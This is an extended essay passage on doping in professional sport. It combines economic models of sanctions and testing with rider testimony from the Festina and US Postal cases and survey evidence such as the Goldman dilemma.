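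His model also has only two athletes, and he leaves larger fields to later research. This is a serious gap because a cyclist who dopes to help his team leader or to keep his contract doesn't expect to win, so he would risk nothing under the simplest version of the plan. The World Anti-Doping Code does not base the length of a ban on finishing position, but an athlete who tests positive at a competition loses his medals and prizes, so the penalty is already heavier for winners.

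### Sanctions of half strength

A penalty too small to stop doping still leaves athletes worse off. Suppose competing costs each of the two equal athletes 30 in training, equipment and lost earnings.

| Expected sanction | What the athletes do | Payoff from the race | Payoff after the cost of entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both dope | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | Both dope | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | Both dope | 20 | −10 |
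| Just over 30 | Neither dopes | 50 | 20 |

When the expected sanction rises from 0 to 20, both athletes still dope and are worse off. An athlete who foresees this may choose another career. Hirschmann's *May Increasing Doping Sanctions Discourage Entry to the Competition?* (2017, first published online in 2015) adds this choice to Haugen's game, so that athletes first decide whether to compete and then whether to dope. He shows that raising a low sanction can reduce the number of competitors if a certain amount of doping remains. Once the sanction is high enough to stop doping, competing is worth more than it was with no sanction.

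An athlete could therefore reasonably support strict enforcement but oppose a slightly tougher version of a weak system, so officials can't conclude that athletes who object to tougher rules want to keep doping. But Hirschmann assumes all athletes are alike, so his model can't show whether those most reluctant to dope would be the ones to leave, which would matter a great deal to a sport that wanted to reform.

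Higher sanctions can also shift doping from one athlete to another. In the cases that Berentsen charts, raising a flat penalty from zero first makes the underdog stop doping while the favorite continues. At somewhat higher penalties both athletes dope some of the time, and the underdog does so more often as the penalty increases. At still higher penalties only the underdog dopes, which gives him his best chance of an upset. Both athletes stay clean only when the penalty is raised beyond that range.

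*Cheating in contests* (2016) supports a similar warning with a model in which athletes choose how much to dope and how hard to work. If drugs can replace legal effort, closer monitoring may increase doping. If drugs and effort reinforce each other, as steroids and weight training do, stricter regulation makes the contest cleaner in the model but always reduces legal effort.

### When the tester also chooses

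The calculations so far use a fixed chance of detection, but officials decide how often to test based on how much doping they expect. Economists call this an inspection game.

Kirstein describes a model with a single athlete and a single tester. The test is always accurate. The tester wants to catch the athlete if he dopes, but doesn't want to pay for a test if he is clean. Suppose a test costs the tester 1 and he counts an undetected doper as a loss of 10, while the athlete gains 30 by doping and pays a penalty of 300 if caught.

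If the tester always tested, the athlete would stay clean and the tests would be a waste. If the tester never tested, the athlete would dope. So the only equilibrium is mixed. The tester tests 10% of the time, because at that rate the expected sanction is 30, which leaves the athlete indifferent between doping and staying clean. The athlete dopes 10% of the time, because at that rate the expected benefit of preventing doping with a test equals the cost of the test.

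Now the sport doubles the penalty to 600. The tester needs to test only 5% of the time, half as often as before, to produce the same expected sanction. But the athlete still dopes 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the price of a test and the tester's loss from doping. Halving the price of a test would cut doping from 10% to 5%.

The result depends on the tester being free to change his mind. If the authorities fixed a rate of testing and stuck to it, as Becker's approach assumes, the harsher penalty would deter doping. Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher (2004), in *On Cheating and Whistleblowing*, explain that such a promise is hard to keep because, if it worked, officials would have to go on paying for tests although everybody knew that nobody was doping. A testing budget that officials could not cut in a clean year would help, as would a tester who gained from the penalty.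 The same paper notes that if the tester received the penalty as a fine, raising it would reduce doping because he would have more reason to look.

Kirstein instead assumes that tests are free but unreliable. His tester wants to punish dopers and avoid punishing clean athletes. If he is sure that everybody is clean, he will treat a positive test as an error and ignore it, and athletes who know this will dope. A completely clean sport is therefore not an equilibrium, even with free tests and a well-meaning tester.

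Suppose a test catches 10% of dopers and wrongly flags 1% of clean athletes, and the tester minds punishing an innocent athlete as much as he values punishing a guilty one. In what Kirstein calls the lenient equilibrium, the athlete stays clean about 91% of the time. A positive test is then equally likely to come from doping or from error, so the tester is indifferent about punishing it. He punishes every positive when the penalty is 333 and half of them when it is 667, and athletes dope equally often in both cases. If he minded a wrongful punishment ten times as much as he valued a correct one, athletes would be clean only half of the time.

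The model has two harsher equilibria, both with more doping. In the "draconian" one, the tester punishes every athlete who tests positive and some who test negative, and with the same numbers athletes are clean only 48% of the time. In the "tyrannic" one, the tester punishes everybody, so staying clean protects nobody and everybody dopes. Kirstein's published version, *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (2014), recommends legal rules that prevent both.

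Strict liability partly solves the problem Kirstein describes, since a panel that must treat every positive test as a violation cannot dismiss one because it believes the sport is clean. Officials still decide whom to test and how often, and his first model applies to that decision. Neither model is evidence of what real testers did when penalties rose, which has to come from the enforcement record.

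### Customers who leave after a scandal

The tester in Kirstein's model wants to catch dopers, but a sports organizer may not, because a doping scandal can drive away spectators, sponsors and broadcasters. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016), in *Nobody's Innocent*, add these customers to the inspection game and find that a boycott meant to punish doping can lead to more doping.

The 2014 preprint of *Nobody's Innocent* illustrates this with invented payoffs. Athletes decide whether to dope, and organizers decide whether to test seriously. Customers, who learn about doping only if a test reveals it, then stay or leave. The organizer's payoffs are as follows.

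| | Organizer tests | Organizer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes dope, customers always stay | 8 | 5 |
| Athletes dope, customers leave after a scandal | 4 | 5 |
| Athletes are clean, customers stay | 6 | 7 |

If customers always stay, the organizer gains by testing when athletes dope, and the result is an ordinary inspection game in which athletes dope 25% of the time. If customers leave after a scandal, catching dopers is worth 4 to the organizer and leaving them alone is worth 5, so the organizer does better not to test, whatever the athletes do. Athletes know this, so they all dope.

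The customers in this version suspect doping only when they see a scandal. The preprint also considers customers who infer how much doping there must be. Doping then falls from 100% to 59%, which is still more than twice the rate with customers who don't care.

Buechel and colleagues conclude that publishing all tests, including the negative ones, is necessary but not sufficient to keep a sport clean. Publication lets customers tell a clean sport from one that does not test seriously. If customers stay only when they see serious testing, the organizer tests and the athletes stay clean. But there is a second equilibrium, in which organizers publish no tests and customers watch anyway because they enjoy the sport and have seen no scandal. Customers who would rather stay cannot credibly threaten to leave, so this equilibrium disappears only if they would truly prefer to leave without proof of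 serious testing.

The preprint suggests an independent rating of how seriously each sport tests, since few spectators could interpret raw data and publishing it could violate athletes' privacy. It also suggests that the police and courts prosecute dopers, since they do not depend on ticket sales. This would work only if they did not need the organizers' help.

How far this applies to a sport depends on how much a scandal costs the organizer. In the example, he stops testing only if losing customers costs him more than 3. Where positive tests don't drive fans away, the ordinary inspection game applies. The model also has no outsider who might expose doping that the organizer ignored. In 1998 the French authorities, not the sport's own testers, exposed the doping at the Tour de France. If an organizer expects the police or a journalist to uncover the doping anyway, and expects customers to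 punish a cover-up more severely than a positive test, he has a reason to find it first.

Organizers in other industries can face the same choice. The preprint's example is a clothing company that could check its suppliers for child labor but would lose customers if it found any.

Berentsen describes an older proposal by the economists Edward Bird and Gert Wagner that also relies on disclosure. Athletes could take any drug as long as they recorded it in a diary, and testers would look only for drugs missing from the diary. Bird and Wagner argued that a list of banned drugs encourages people to invent drugs that are not on it. Their scheme would still work only if athletes believed that testers were looking for unrecorded drugs.

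### Letting the loser accuse the winner

Testers know less about doping than the athletes do, and *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* proposes a way to use the athletes' knowledge. In its model, two athletes compete, and if only one dopes, he always wins. A doped athlete who loses can therefore be certain that the winner doped too, while a clean athlete who loses cannot tell whether the winner doped or was simply better.

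After the race, the tester asks the loser whether the winner doped and tests the winner only if the loser says yes. The loser receives a small reward if the test confirms the accusation, pays a fine if it doesn't, and faces no penalty for his own doping. With suitable rewards and fines, doped losers accuse the winner and clean losers don't.

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal athletes and a prize of 100. The reward is 10, a test costs the tester half of what he gains from catching a doper, and doping does not harm the athletes' health. The penalty comes on top of losing the prize.

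| Penalty | Chance that each athlete dopes, ordinary testing | With accusations | Share of winners tested, ordinary testing | With accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 29% | 26% | 15% | 7% |
| 900 | 29% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

Under ordinary testing, tripling the penalty again only reduces the number of tests, but when athletes can accuse their rivals, it cuts doping by more than half. A doper's risk then comes from a doped rival who will report him, so the tester's wish to save money no longer weakens the penalty's effect. Athletes are also better off than under ordinary testing because they meet fewer dopers.

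The penalty has to be large, because if it is too small, so many athletes dope that the tester wants to test even when nobody accuses the winner, and the scheme breaks down. The scheme is also harder to justify when tests are cheap. If a test cost only a tenth of what catching a doper was worth, ordinary testing would hold doping at about 5%, and accusations would improve on that only if the penalty were worth more than 18 times the prize. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion about companies, based on a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant.

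Berentsen and colleagues show that the scheme can still work with weaker drugs and imperfect tests, though a doped loser is then less sure of his accusation. A larger problem is that the model covers a single race, while real athletes meet again, and one who accuses a rival reveals that he doped himself. In cycling he would also break the code of silence that Shermer describes. The World Anti-Doping Code offers a weaker incentive, since an athlete who helps expose others normally still serves at least a quarter of his ban. Experimenters have also tried making competitors share liability for each other's cheating, which gives them a reason to watch one another even without a reward.

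### Evidence that builds up over seasons

Repeated competition can also keep athletes honest, but only if they find out about each other's cheating. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have to infer cheating from statistics. The players agree on how to behave and keep testing whether the record fits the agreement. When the evidence against somebody is strong enough, they all switch permanently to a punishment. The paper cites the biological passport as a practical example, because it too collects noisy measurements over time until clean behavior becomes an unlikely explanation.

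Capitaine and colleagues prove that such a strategy can sustain cooperation, at least approximately, if the players care enough about the future, and that they must care more when detection is slower. An agreement between the two equal athletes to stay clean held if each expected more than three further seasons, assuming they discovered cheating at once. If discovery takes five seasons on average, the paper's formula requires about 17 further seasons. If the tests also carry a 5% risk of ever punishing an honest athlete, it requires about 24, because staying clean benefits an athlete less if they may be punished anyway. Few athletes have careers that long, so slow tests would need to be backed by bans and fines.

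The calculation is only a rough guide to doping. In the formal model, each player sees what the others did in every round and has to infer the probabilities with which they chose. Doping is hidden, and a blood value is at best an indirect sign of it, so the proof does not directly cover the passport.

If an ordinary test has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a clean athlete has a 39% chance of at least one false positive in 50 tests. Capitaine and colleagues also find a trade-off between two other ways of testing repeatedly. The first is a test that officials can check continually, with a cap on the total risk of false punishment however long it runs, but they can guarantee deterrence only for players who cheat at a steady rate. The second judges the record in separate blocks of fixed length. It also deters players who vary their cheating, but it doesn't cap the risk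 of eventually punishing an honest player. Officials who use this kind of evidence have to decide whether they worry more about athletes who change their behavior or about punishing a clean one.

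## Testimony and interviews: what athletes knew and why they doped

The effect of a warning depends on what athletes already believe about a drug, and those beliefs are hard to find out because athletes dope in secret. Professional road cycling has the fullest record, mainly because two scandals pushed riders to talk, and researchers have since interviewed others in confidence.

### Festina and US Postal

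The Festina affair began in July 1998, days before the start of the Tour de France, when French customs officers near the Belgian border stopped one of the Festina cycling team's cars and found EPO, growth hormone and other drugs. The team's director admitted that the team organized its riders' doping, and the Tour expelled the team. Several riders confessed within weeks. Richard Virenque, the team's star, denied doping until his trial in 2000.

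Lance Armstrong won the next seven Tours, the first six with the US Postal Service team. In 2012 the United States Anti-Doping Agency, or USADA, published more than 1,000 pages of evidence that the team had run a doping program. The evidence included payment records, emails, laboratory results and sworn testimony from 26 people, 15 of them riders. Armstrong lost all seven titles and received a lifetime ban.

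Four of the riders explain in some detail how they came to dope. *Affidavit of Frankie Andreu* covers a career that began in 1989. *Affidavit of Jonathan Vaughters* gives the account of a team manager who wanted his team to race clean. *Affidavit of Christian Vande Velde* describes joining US Postal as a 21-year-old track cyclist. In *Affidavit of David Zabriskie*, Zabriskie says he vowed as a boy never to take drugs because he had seen what they did to his father.

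| Rider | First banned drug he described using or buying knowingly | How it came about | Health worries he mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreu | EPO, 1996 | He and his teammates were losing to riders who used it | None of his own |
| Vaughters | EPO, between 1994 and 1996 | A team doctor said it would restore his natural hematocrit | Catching mad cow disease from another product |
| Vande Velde | Testosterone, 1999 | The team doctor offered it during the Tour | EPO's risks, among several other worries |
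| Zabriskie | EPO, 2003 | The team's director and doctor brought it to a meeting | Safety, fertility and changes to his body |

### What they thought the drugs would do to them

Zabriskie asked the most questions. In 2003, soon after he finished fifth in the Four Days of Dunkirk, a French race, he and his teammate Michael Barry met the team's director, Johan Bruyneel, and its doctor, Luis Garcia del Moral, at a café in Girona, Spain. Bruyneel and del Moral had brought EPO. Zabriskie asked whether it was safe, whether he would still be able to have children, and whether it would change his body or make his ears grow. Bruyneel told him that "everyone is doing it", and that if EPO were dangerous, no professional cyclist would be having children. When Zabriskie ran out of questions, the four men went to Barry's apartment, where del Moral injected both riders. Zabriskie later called home in tears.

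Bruyneel's answer covered fertility but not blood clots, EPO's main danger. Knowing that his teammates had children did not help Zabriskie judge his own risk of a clot. He knew enough to be afraid, but he relied for the details on two men who wanted him to take the drug.

Vande Velde said he was worn down by the secrecy, the chance of a positive test, the needle marks he had to cover, his dislike of injecting himself, the potential health risks of EPO, and the danger of exceeding cycling's hematocrit limit. Health was one concern, but most of the others were about getting caught. When del Moral offered him testosterone during the 1999 Tour and wanted a yes or no, Vande Velde asked only whether it would leave his body in time. He and a teammate once became very sick from EPO that they believed had got too warm, and he was still using the drug in 2004.

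The riders' families worried more openly. According to Vaughters, wives and girlfriends were concerned about the health risks, and more than one wife told his own wife how much she hated the doping. Vaughters worried about Actovegin, an extract of calf's blood that the team doctor injected to improve circulation. He asked an acquaintance whether he could catch mad cow disease from it, and the acquaintance told him he would be fine.

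Interviews with Swiss riders gave similar results. In *Health and doping in elite-level cycling* (2012), Lentillon-Kaestner, Hagger and Hardcastle reported on 16 cyclists interviewed in 2007. Eight were former professionals who had raced before the Festina affair, and the other eight were young elite riders. For most of them, perceived health risks did not affect the decision to dope, and they tended to play down the side effects. One former rider, however, said he had stayed clean for his health.

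This is the most direct evidence that fear of harm did little to stop riders, but the sample is small and comes from one country. The former professionals were also looking back over nine years or more. A man who took EPO in the 1990s and felt well in 2007 had reason to think the risk was small, whatever he thought at the time. Playing down the side effects may also have made the decision easier to live with. In that case, riders rated the harm as low partly because they had doped, and they would have been reluctant to believe a warning.

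The exception matters for the models, in which equal athletes value their health equally. The Swiss rider faced much the same drugs and rivals as his colleagues but chose differently, so he either expected more harm from doping or cared more about the harm. If he expected more harm, better information might have changed some of the others' minds.

### Injections that doctors called vitamins

Some of the Swiss riders had taken drugs that team doctors told them were vitamins. The US Postal riders also received injections without knowing what was in them. The team called these injections "recovery", and the doctors said they contained vitamins. Zabriskie refused them for the first part of 2001 because he feared they might be a doping product. He changed his mind in 2002, after reading the packaging whenever he could and finding only vitamins listed.

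He may have been right. None of the four riders said that the ordinary recovery injections contained a banned drug, so their testimony does not prove that the doctors lied. But the injections got riders used to accepting a needle without knowing exactly what was in it. At the first EPO injection, del Moral told Zabriskie that it should go into the vein, just as the recovery injections did.

On other occasions the doctor refused to answer at all. Andreu recalled that during the 1999 Tour del Moral came into the team camper with syringes wrapped in foil, injected everyone, and would not tell him what was in them. In 2001 del Moral gave Vande Velde and a teammate an injection at the Milan–San Remo race. He refused to name the substance, and Vande Velde never found out what it was. Right afterwards del Moral asked whether they felt nauseous, and after the race he asked what they had thought of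 it.

*Doping in elite cycling* (Filleul, d'Arripe-Longueville and colleagues, 2024) reports video interviews from 2020 to 2022 with ten French-speaking cyclists who admitted doping. Three were current riders and seven were former riders, and two of the ten were women. Eight described doping that somebody else organized, often a team doctor or manager who supplied the drugs and set the doses.

One of these riders probably suspected what the drug was but avoided finding out, saying "I was trying so hard not to look at what it was". The rider knew little about EPO except that it was bad, and was controlled by a violent coach who threatened to kill himself and presented EPO as the cure for the rider's anemia. A pamphlet on the dangers of EPO would have been little use to this athlete, but someone to report the coach to might have helped.

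### Rivals, teams and jobs

Andreu's account is closest to the economists' story. He rode for the Motorola team while EPO was spreading through professional cycling, and he said his teammates came to agree they needed it because so many competitors were using it. In 1996 he and a teammate, Kevin Livingston, drove to Switzerland and bought it at a pharmacy. He doesn't say a director told them to go. When his wife found EO in their refrigerator in 1999, he told her, "This is the only way I can keep up in the Tour."

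Andreu also refused to work with Michele Ferrari, an Italian doctor with a reputation for supplying drugs, although Armstrong urged him to several times. He didn't want to be associated with Ferrari, who was also expensive. Andreu doped to keep his place among riders who doped, but passed up a chance to do it more effectively.

Vaughters said that by 1998 he and Armstrong were "under no illusions that we could be successful without EPO". George Hincapie, another teammate, said in a public statement quoted by The Independent's *Cycling* in 2012 that drug use was so widespread that nobody could compete at the highest level without it.

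The best evidence that a rider would have preferred a clean field concerns Vande Velde. Vaughters, who roomed with him in 1998, thought Vande Velde accepted that he would probably have to dope someday but hoped that a test for EPO would arrive first. The test came too late for him. An athlete who wanted to be the only one doping would have had no reason to hope for a test. Vande Velde seems to have thought a reliable test would spare him the decision, as it would in an assurance game.

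Riders' information about their rivals was no better than their information about harm. Bruyneel told Zabriskie that everyone who had beaten him at Dunkirk was on drugs, as were some who had finished behind him. Zabriskie could not check this, and Bruyneel had a reason to exaggerate. Zabriskie had just finished fifth without EPO, so he didn't need it to be a useful professional, though he might have needed it to win. When Vaughters moved to the French team Crédit Agricole after years as a professional, he was surprised at how little doping there was. Filleul and colleagues found that younger riders who doped alone, without telling anyone in the sport, also believed that everyone was doing it.

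Athletes can also come to believe that a drug works because their rivals use it. One of the French-speaking riders reasoned that EPO must be effective because so many cyclists used it. A rumor that rivals are doping can therefore make doping look both more necessary and more useful.

For Vande Velde, pressure from his team became a stronger reason to dope than competition with his rivals. In 2001 and early 2002 he spent more time off Ferrari's program than on it, and he did not tell Ferrari when he stopped. The team left him out of the 2002 Tour. That August, Armstrong called him to his apartment, where Ferrari was waiting, and told him that he had to follow the program exactly if he wanted to stay on the team. He complied for a time. He gave up doping for good in April 2006, while on a team without an organized program.

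Under an ultimatum of this kind, a rider who stays clean loses his job rather than just some races. Warning him about the harm of doping or proving that all his rivals are clean would not remove that threat.

Pay only partly explains why Zabriskie doped. After a poor first season, the team cut his salary from $40,000 to $15,000, and he had to beg for that. But by the time he took EPO, he had agreed to $50,000 for 2003 and $65,000 for 2004. He thought riders like him were expendable, but the meeting in the café tipped his decision. There, a director he looked up to told him that EPO was normal, and Barry decided to accept it.

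Rivalry was only one of many reasons the French-speaking riders gave for doping. All ten described physical exhaustion and a strong desire to win, and eight had had depressive episodes connected with their doping. Five reported harassment or control, often by a coach. Five mentioned high stakes for their careers or finances but said little about them. One rider took cortisone simply "because others were doing it".

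These numbers can't show which reason mattered most. Filleul and colleagues interviewed only riders who had doped, and many clean cyclists are also exhausted and desperate to win. The researchers also looked specifically for periods when riders were vulnerable, and the riders who volunteered may have recovered unusually well from doping. The interviews do show that some riders doped for reasons the race model leaves out, such as depression or fear of a coach.

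### Did EPO kill riders around 1990?

In the early 1990s, newspapers reported that EPO had killed young cyclists, most of them Dutch or Belgian. Accounts often put the number at about 18, and medical articles and anti-doping campaigns repeated the story. If it was true, riders who took EPO later in the decade had seen colleagues die of it and doped anyway.

In *The Invention of a "Drug of Mass Destruction"* (2011), the historian Bernat López challenged the story that EPO had killed a number of cyclists. He traced how the claim passed from one publication to the next and found no evidence linking the deaths to EPO. Young athletes sometimes die suddenly of undiagnosed heart conditions, so a list of dead cyclists does not show that EPO killed them. That would take evidence that these riders had used EPO, that clots or something similar killed them, and that more of them died than would normally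 be expected.

López's argument rules out the deaths as evidence that EPO was killing cyclists, but it doesn't show that the drug was safe. No test at the time could have found manufactured EPO in the dead riders, and the fairest conclusion is that nobody knows whether any of them died of it.

The rumor that EPO killed 18 men may matter even if it was false, because riders may have believed it. A rider who had heard it and took EPO anyway probably thought the drug was more dangerous than the evidence supported, so accurate information would have reassured him. That would strengthen the case that fear did not stop riders. But it isn't clear how many of them believed the rumor. None of the four US Postal riders mentioned the deaths in his statement, and Zabriskie's questions in 2003 suggest that he had no settled idea of the danger.

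An exaggerated warning can also make later ones less credible. A rider who hears that EPO is deadly, and then meets dozens of healthy teammates who use it, may stop listening to doctors. Bruyneel's remark about professional cyclists having children similarly invited Zabriskie to judge the drug by the healthy users around him.

### East German athletes who did not know

East Germany gave steroids to its athletes as state policy. After the country collapsed, Franke and Berendonk used secret reports and doctoral theses to reconstruct the program in *Hormonal Doping and Androgenization of Athletes* (1997). Doctors and scientists treated several thousand athletes a year, including minors. They concentrated on women and girls because male hormones improved their performances the most. They also recorded the damage, some of which required surgery.

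Many of these athletes believed the pills were vitamins. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted the former head of East German sport, Manfred Ewald, and the program's senior doctor, Manfred Höppner, as accessories to causing bodily harm to female athletes.

A 14-year-old swimmer whose coach gave her a drug and called it a vitamin did not choose to dope, so the claim that informed athletes could not stop does not apply to her. Information about the harm could have made a great difference to her, which helps explain why officials kept it from her and her parents. The officials were racing against other countries and knew about much of the harm, but their own bodies were not at risk. An athlete deciding for himself will stop if he expects enough harm. Officials have no such limit when their athletes bear the harm, so learning more about it need not change what they do.

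US Postal fell between the East German program and two athletes deciding for themselves. Its riders were adults and mostly knew when they were taking EPO. But the director and the doctors planned the doping, and Armstrong enforced it in Vande Velde's case. They had much to gain from a rider's better performance and did not share the danger to his health, even if some of them also doped.

### How much did they know?

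Most professional cyclists who took EPO in the late 1990s and early 2000s knew that it carried some risk to their health. Zabriskie and Vande Velde both worried about it, the riders' partners talked about it, and the Swiss interviews suggest that riders had heard of side effects even when they dismissed them. The main exceptions are riders who took unidentified injections. The children in the East German program did not know even that what they took carried some risk.

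Hardly any riders can have known how large the risk was, because the evidence was so thin that even an honest doctor could have given only a rough answer in 2003. The doctors and directors who did answer were not neutral. Riders knew their own hematocrit very well because the team measured it constantly, mainly to keep them below the limit when testers came. Vaughters described how staff gave riders saline to dilute their blood before a check, which would get a rider past the test but would not make his doping safe.

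Weighing the risk well is harder still, and many of these riders were in a poor state to do it. Vande Velde had a few minutes to answer del Moral in the middle of the Tour. Others decided when they were exhausted or depressed. A rushed choice can still reflect what a rider wants, and he may reasonably think that a career is worth some danger. The Goldman question, whether an athlete would take a drug that guaranteed victory but killed them within a few years, is an attempt to measure how athletes make that trade.

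"Full knowledge" is therefore too strong. These riders knew they were running a risk of unknown size, and most decided that keeping up was worth it. This supports a weaker claim, that general warnings about the dangers of doping would have changed little because riders had already heard them. It does not show that precise, trustworthy figures would have failed, since nobody had any to give them. Andreu, who never mentioned his own health, would probably have bought EPO anyway. But Zabriskie had been suspicious enough to refuse even vitamin injections, and an independent doctor who told him about clots could have given him a reason to refuse EPO.

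### What a confession can prove

The riders' statements are strong evidence that they doped. The riders testified under penalty of perjury, admitted things that damaged their reputations, and could lose the benefits of cooperating with USADA if they lied. Their accounts also overlap. Vaughters and Vande Velde both described a stage of the 1998 Tour of Spain in which Armstrong sent them back to the team car for cortisone and the director gave them an aspirin instead. The two were close friends and had discussed some of these events, so their memories are not fully independent, but USADA also had documents.

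Athletes' reasons for doping are harder to verify. Filleul and colleagues classify "because others were doing it" as moral disengagement, a way of avoiding blame, while an economist would read it as a plain description of the incentives. A rider who doped reluctantly would say that everyone did it, but so would one who doped eagerly and is now ashamed. Riders who gave statements in 2012 also had reason to emphasize pressure from above, because USADA was building a case against Armstrong and the people who ran his team.

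They had also been less frank before. In 2005 Vaughters signed a statement for Armstrong's lawyers denying any knowledge of doping on that year's team. This was true, because he had not ridden for that team, but it left out everything he knew about 1999. A year later he admitted to a reporter that he had used EPO, but anonymously, to protect his job. Andreu attributed the silence in cycling largely to self-interest, since riders who spoke about doping found it hard to stay employed. A rider's account may therefore depend on what he stands to lose by giving it.

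Riders' actions at the time are better evidence of motive than their later statements. Andreu bought EPO when he believed his competitors were using it. Vaughters used less after moving to a team with little doping, although he was also finishing an old supply. Vande Velde stopped after leaving the teams that organized it. Zabriskie last doped in June 2006 and said he was ecstatic to have it behind him. But Spanish police had raided a blood-doping ring in Madrid that May, so fear of exposure could explain the timing just as well as a change of heart.

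Confessions cannot show what a rider would have done if he had known the true risk or had been sure that his rivals were clean. Most of the witnesses also stayed in the sport and doped. Riders who learned of the dangers, refused the drugs and left for other work are mostly missing from the testimony because they had nothing to confess, and there may have been many of them.

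## Surveys: what athletes say they would accept and how many have doped

Unlike confessions, surveys also reach athletes who refused drugs, but an athlete can lie to a researcher as easily as to a doping officer.

### The Goldman question

In *The Sports Medicine Book* (1978), Mirkin and Hoffman described asking top runners whether they would take a pill that would make them Olympic champions and kill them within a year. More than half said yes. The result stunned Bob Goldman, an American physician, who put a similar question to athletes in the sports he knew best, mostly weightlifters and field competitors. His imaginary drug would let them win every competition for five years and then kill them. In 1984 he reported that 103 of 198 athletes (52%) would take it. He later wrote that he had run a series of polls in the mid and late 1980s.

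The result became famous through a 1997 article in *Sports Illustrated*. According to the article, Goldman had polled athletes every two years since 1982, and about half had accepted each time. The article also reported a 1995 poll in which the choice did not involve dying, and 195 of 198 athletes said they would take a banned drug if they were sure to win and not get caught.

Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg (2017), in *Dying to Win?*, traced the story to its sources and found little support for it. Goldman never explained how he chose his athletes, and no journal reviewed his polls. His books contain no 1995 poll and no sign that he polled athletes every two years. Moston and colleagues also found it odd that just over half of athletes accepted every time, even though Mirkin's pill would kill them in one year and Goldman's in five. Later researchers copied the magazine's details, and some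 misreported "every two years" as twice a year.

For a long time, researchers surveyed only athletes. Connor and Mazanov (2009), in *Would you dope?*, telephoned 250 adults in Sydney and asked whether they would accept an Olympic gold medal if it meant dying in five years. Two said yes. Connor and Mazanov concluded that athletes differ markedly from other people, though they acknowledged that a 50-year-old might not care about an Olympic medal.

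The contrast disappeared when researchers put the question to athletes again. Connor, Woolf and Mazanov (2013), in *Would they dope?*, approached 212 athletes at a track and field meet in Canada. Their average age was 21, and about a fifth had competed internationally. Some answered an interviewer and the others typed their answers into a laptop, which made no detectable difference. Each athlete considered three bargains, all with a guaranteed Olympic gold medal:

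| Drug | Would take it, out of 212 |
|---|---|
| Illegal, undetectable, kills in five years | 2 |
| Legal, kills in five years | 13 |
| Illegal, undetectable, no death mentioned | 25 |

British researchers got similar answers from 403 athletes aged 12 to 21. About 7% said they would or probably would take a drug that guaranteed success, and 1% would take it even if it shortened their lives.

Certain death therefore deters nearly everyone, including most of those who would otherwise cheat. Even the two athletes who accepted the original bargain may not have meant it. Nobody in the Canadian sample accepted both the legal drug that kills and the illegal drug that doesn't, so each of the two must have refused at least one easier version of the bargain they accepted.

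Connor and colleagues suggested that athletes had changed since Goldman's day, either because they knew more about the risks and the rules or because doping had become so stigmatized that fewer would admit to considering it. Moston and colleagues doubt that the old figure is a usable baseline. They also note that WADA funded the retest, and that the proposal described a fall in acceptance as evidence that anti-doping rules and education had worked. If acceptance had stayed high, WADA could have argued that athletes needed protection from themselves. They do credit Connor and colleagues with interpreting the result cautiously.

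The old figure still influences policy. In 2016, three years after the Canadian result was published, a British parliamentary committee asked Nicole Sapstead, the head of UKAD, whether the threat of a criminal record might deter young athletes. She replied that more than half of athletes in one study would take a pill that would make them win even if it killed them, so a criminal charge might not stop them.

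### A bargain without rivals

The drug in Goldman's question guarantees a medal whatever other competitors do, so an athlete's answer measures how much he would risk for glory. In a doping race, a drug may only keep him level with others who take it, and the harm is uncertain and usually much smaller than death in five years. An athlete could therefore refuse Goldman's bargain and still use EPO to keep his place on a team.

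The answers do bear on what the models assume athletes care about. The third Canadian bargain offered certain victory with no chance of getting caught and no stated harm. An athlete who cared only about prizes, health and punishment would accept it, yet 187 of 212 refused. Some may have refused because they dislike winning unfairly, as the athletes in Eber's fair-play model do. Others may have given the answer they thought proper.

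A third possibility comes from *The Goldman Dilemma is dead* (2016), for which Woolf, Mazanov and Connor interviewed elite athletes about how they understood the question. According to a summary by Adelphi University, the athletes did not believe that a pill could replace training, nutrition and skill. They also saw winning as a reward for years of work by themselves, their coaches and their parents, which a pill would have spoiled. Refusing the pill may therefore be poor evidence that an athlete would refuse real drugs such as steroids, which don't replace training, so a user can still feel that he earned his medal.

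*Trading Health Risks for Glory* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single bargain with a series of hypothetical trade-offs between health and winning. These trade-offs fit the models better, because in the models an athlete's decision depends on how much harm he will accept for a given gain. But to test the race itself, a survey would also have to vary what rivals do.

### What athletes believe about their rivals

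When asked which kind of contest they would rather enter, 89% of the athletes surveyed in *Incongruence in Doping Related Attitudes, Beliefs and Opinions* preferred one without doping, 11% preferred one in which both sides dope, and none wanted to be the only one doping. Taken at face value, these preferences fit an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The answers are hard to take entirely at face value, because choosing to dope alone amounts to admitting a wish to cheat. Admitted dopers' answers are more revealing, since they had less left to hide. Among them, 45% preferred a contest in which both sides dope, compared with 6% of clean athletes. The other 55% apparently would have preferred a clean contest even though they doped, so the claim that dopers wanted a clean field seems to hold for about half of them. Those who preferred that both sides dope may respond unusually well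 to drugs, or may want to perform as well as possible by any means.

Athletes who dope also tend to think that others do. *Virtue or Pretense?* compared what athletes said with tests of their hair. Three of the four who admitted doping believed that most top athletes doped both in training and in competition, and the fourth believed they doped in training. Two of the four clean athletes also thought that most top athletes doped. Athletes who denied doping but whose hair tests showed it gave the lowest estimates of how many others doped, and claimed to feel no pressure to dope. These groups are far too small to establish a pattern. But in larger surveys, athletes who hide their own doping may also hide what they believe about their rivals, which would make the link between belief and doping look weaker than it is.

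The link between doping and believing that others dope could arise in three ways. In the race model, an athlete dopes because he believes his rivals do. Doping could also lead him to believe that others dope, because people tend to see their own behavior as common, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Marijuana users, for example, overestimate how many other people use marijuana. *Comfort in big numbers* (Petróczi, Mazanov and colleagues, 2008) proposed that an athlete's estimate of doping among others might even reveal whether he dopes. *Inside athletes' minds* notes that later evidence made this look unsafe. Finally, an athlete in a sport or team with a lot of doping is both more likely to dope and more likely to be right that others do.

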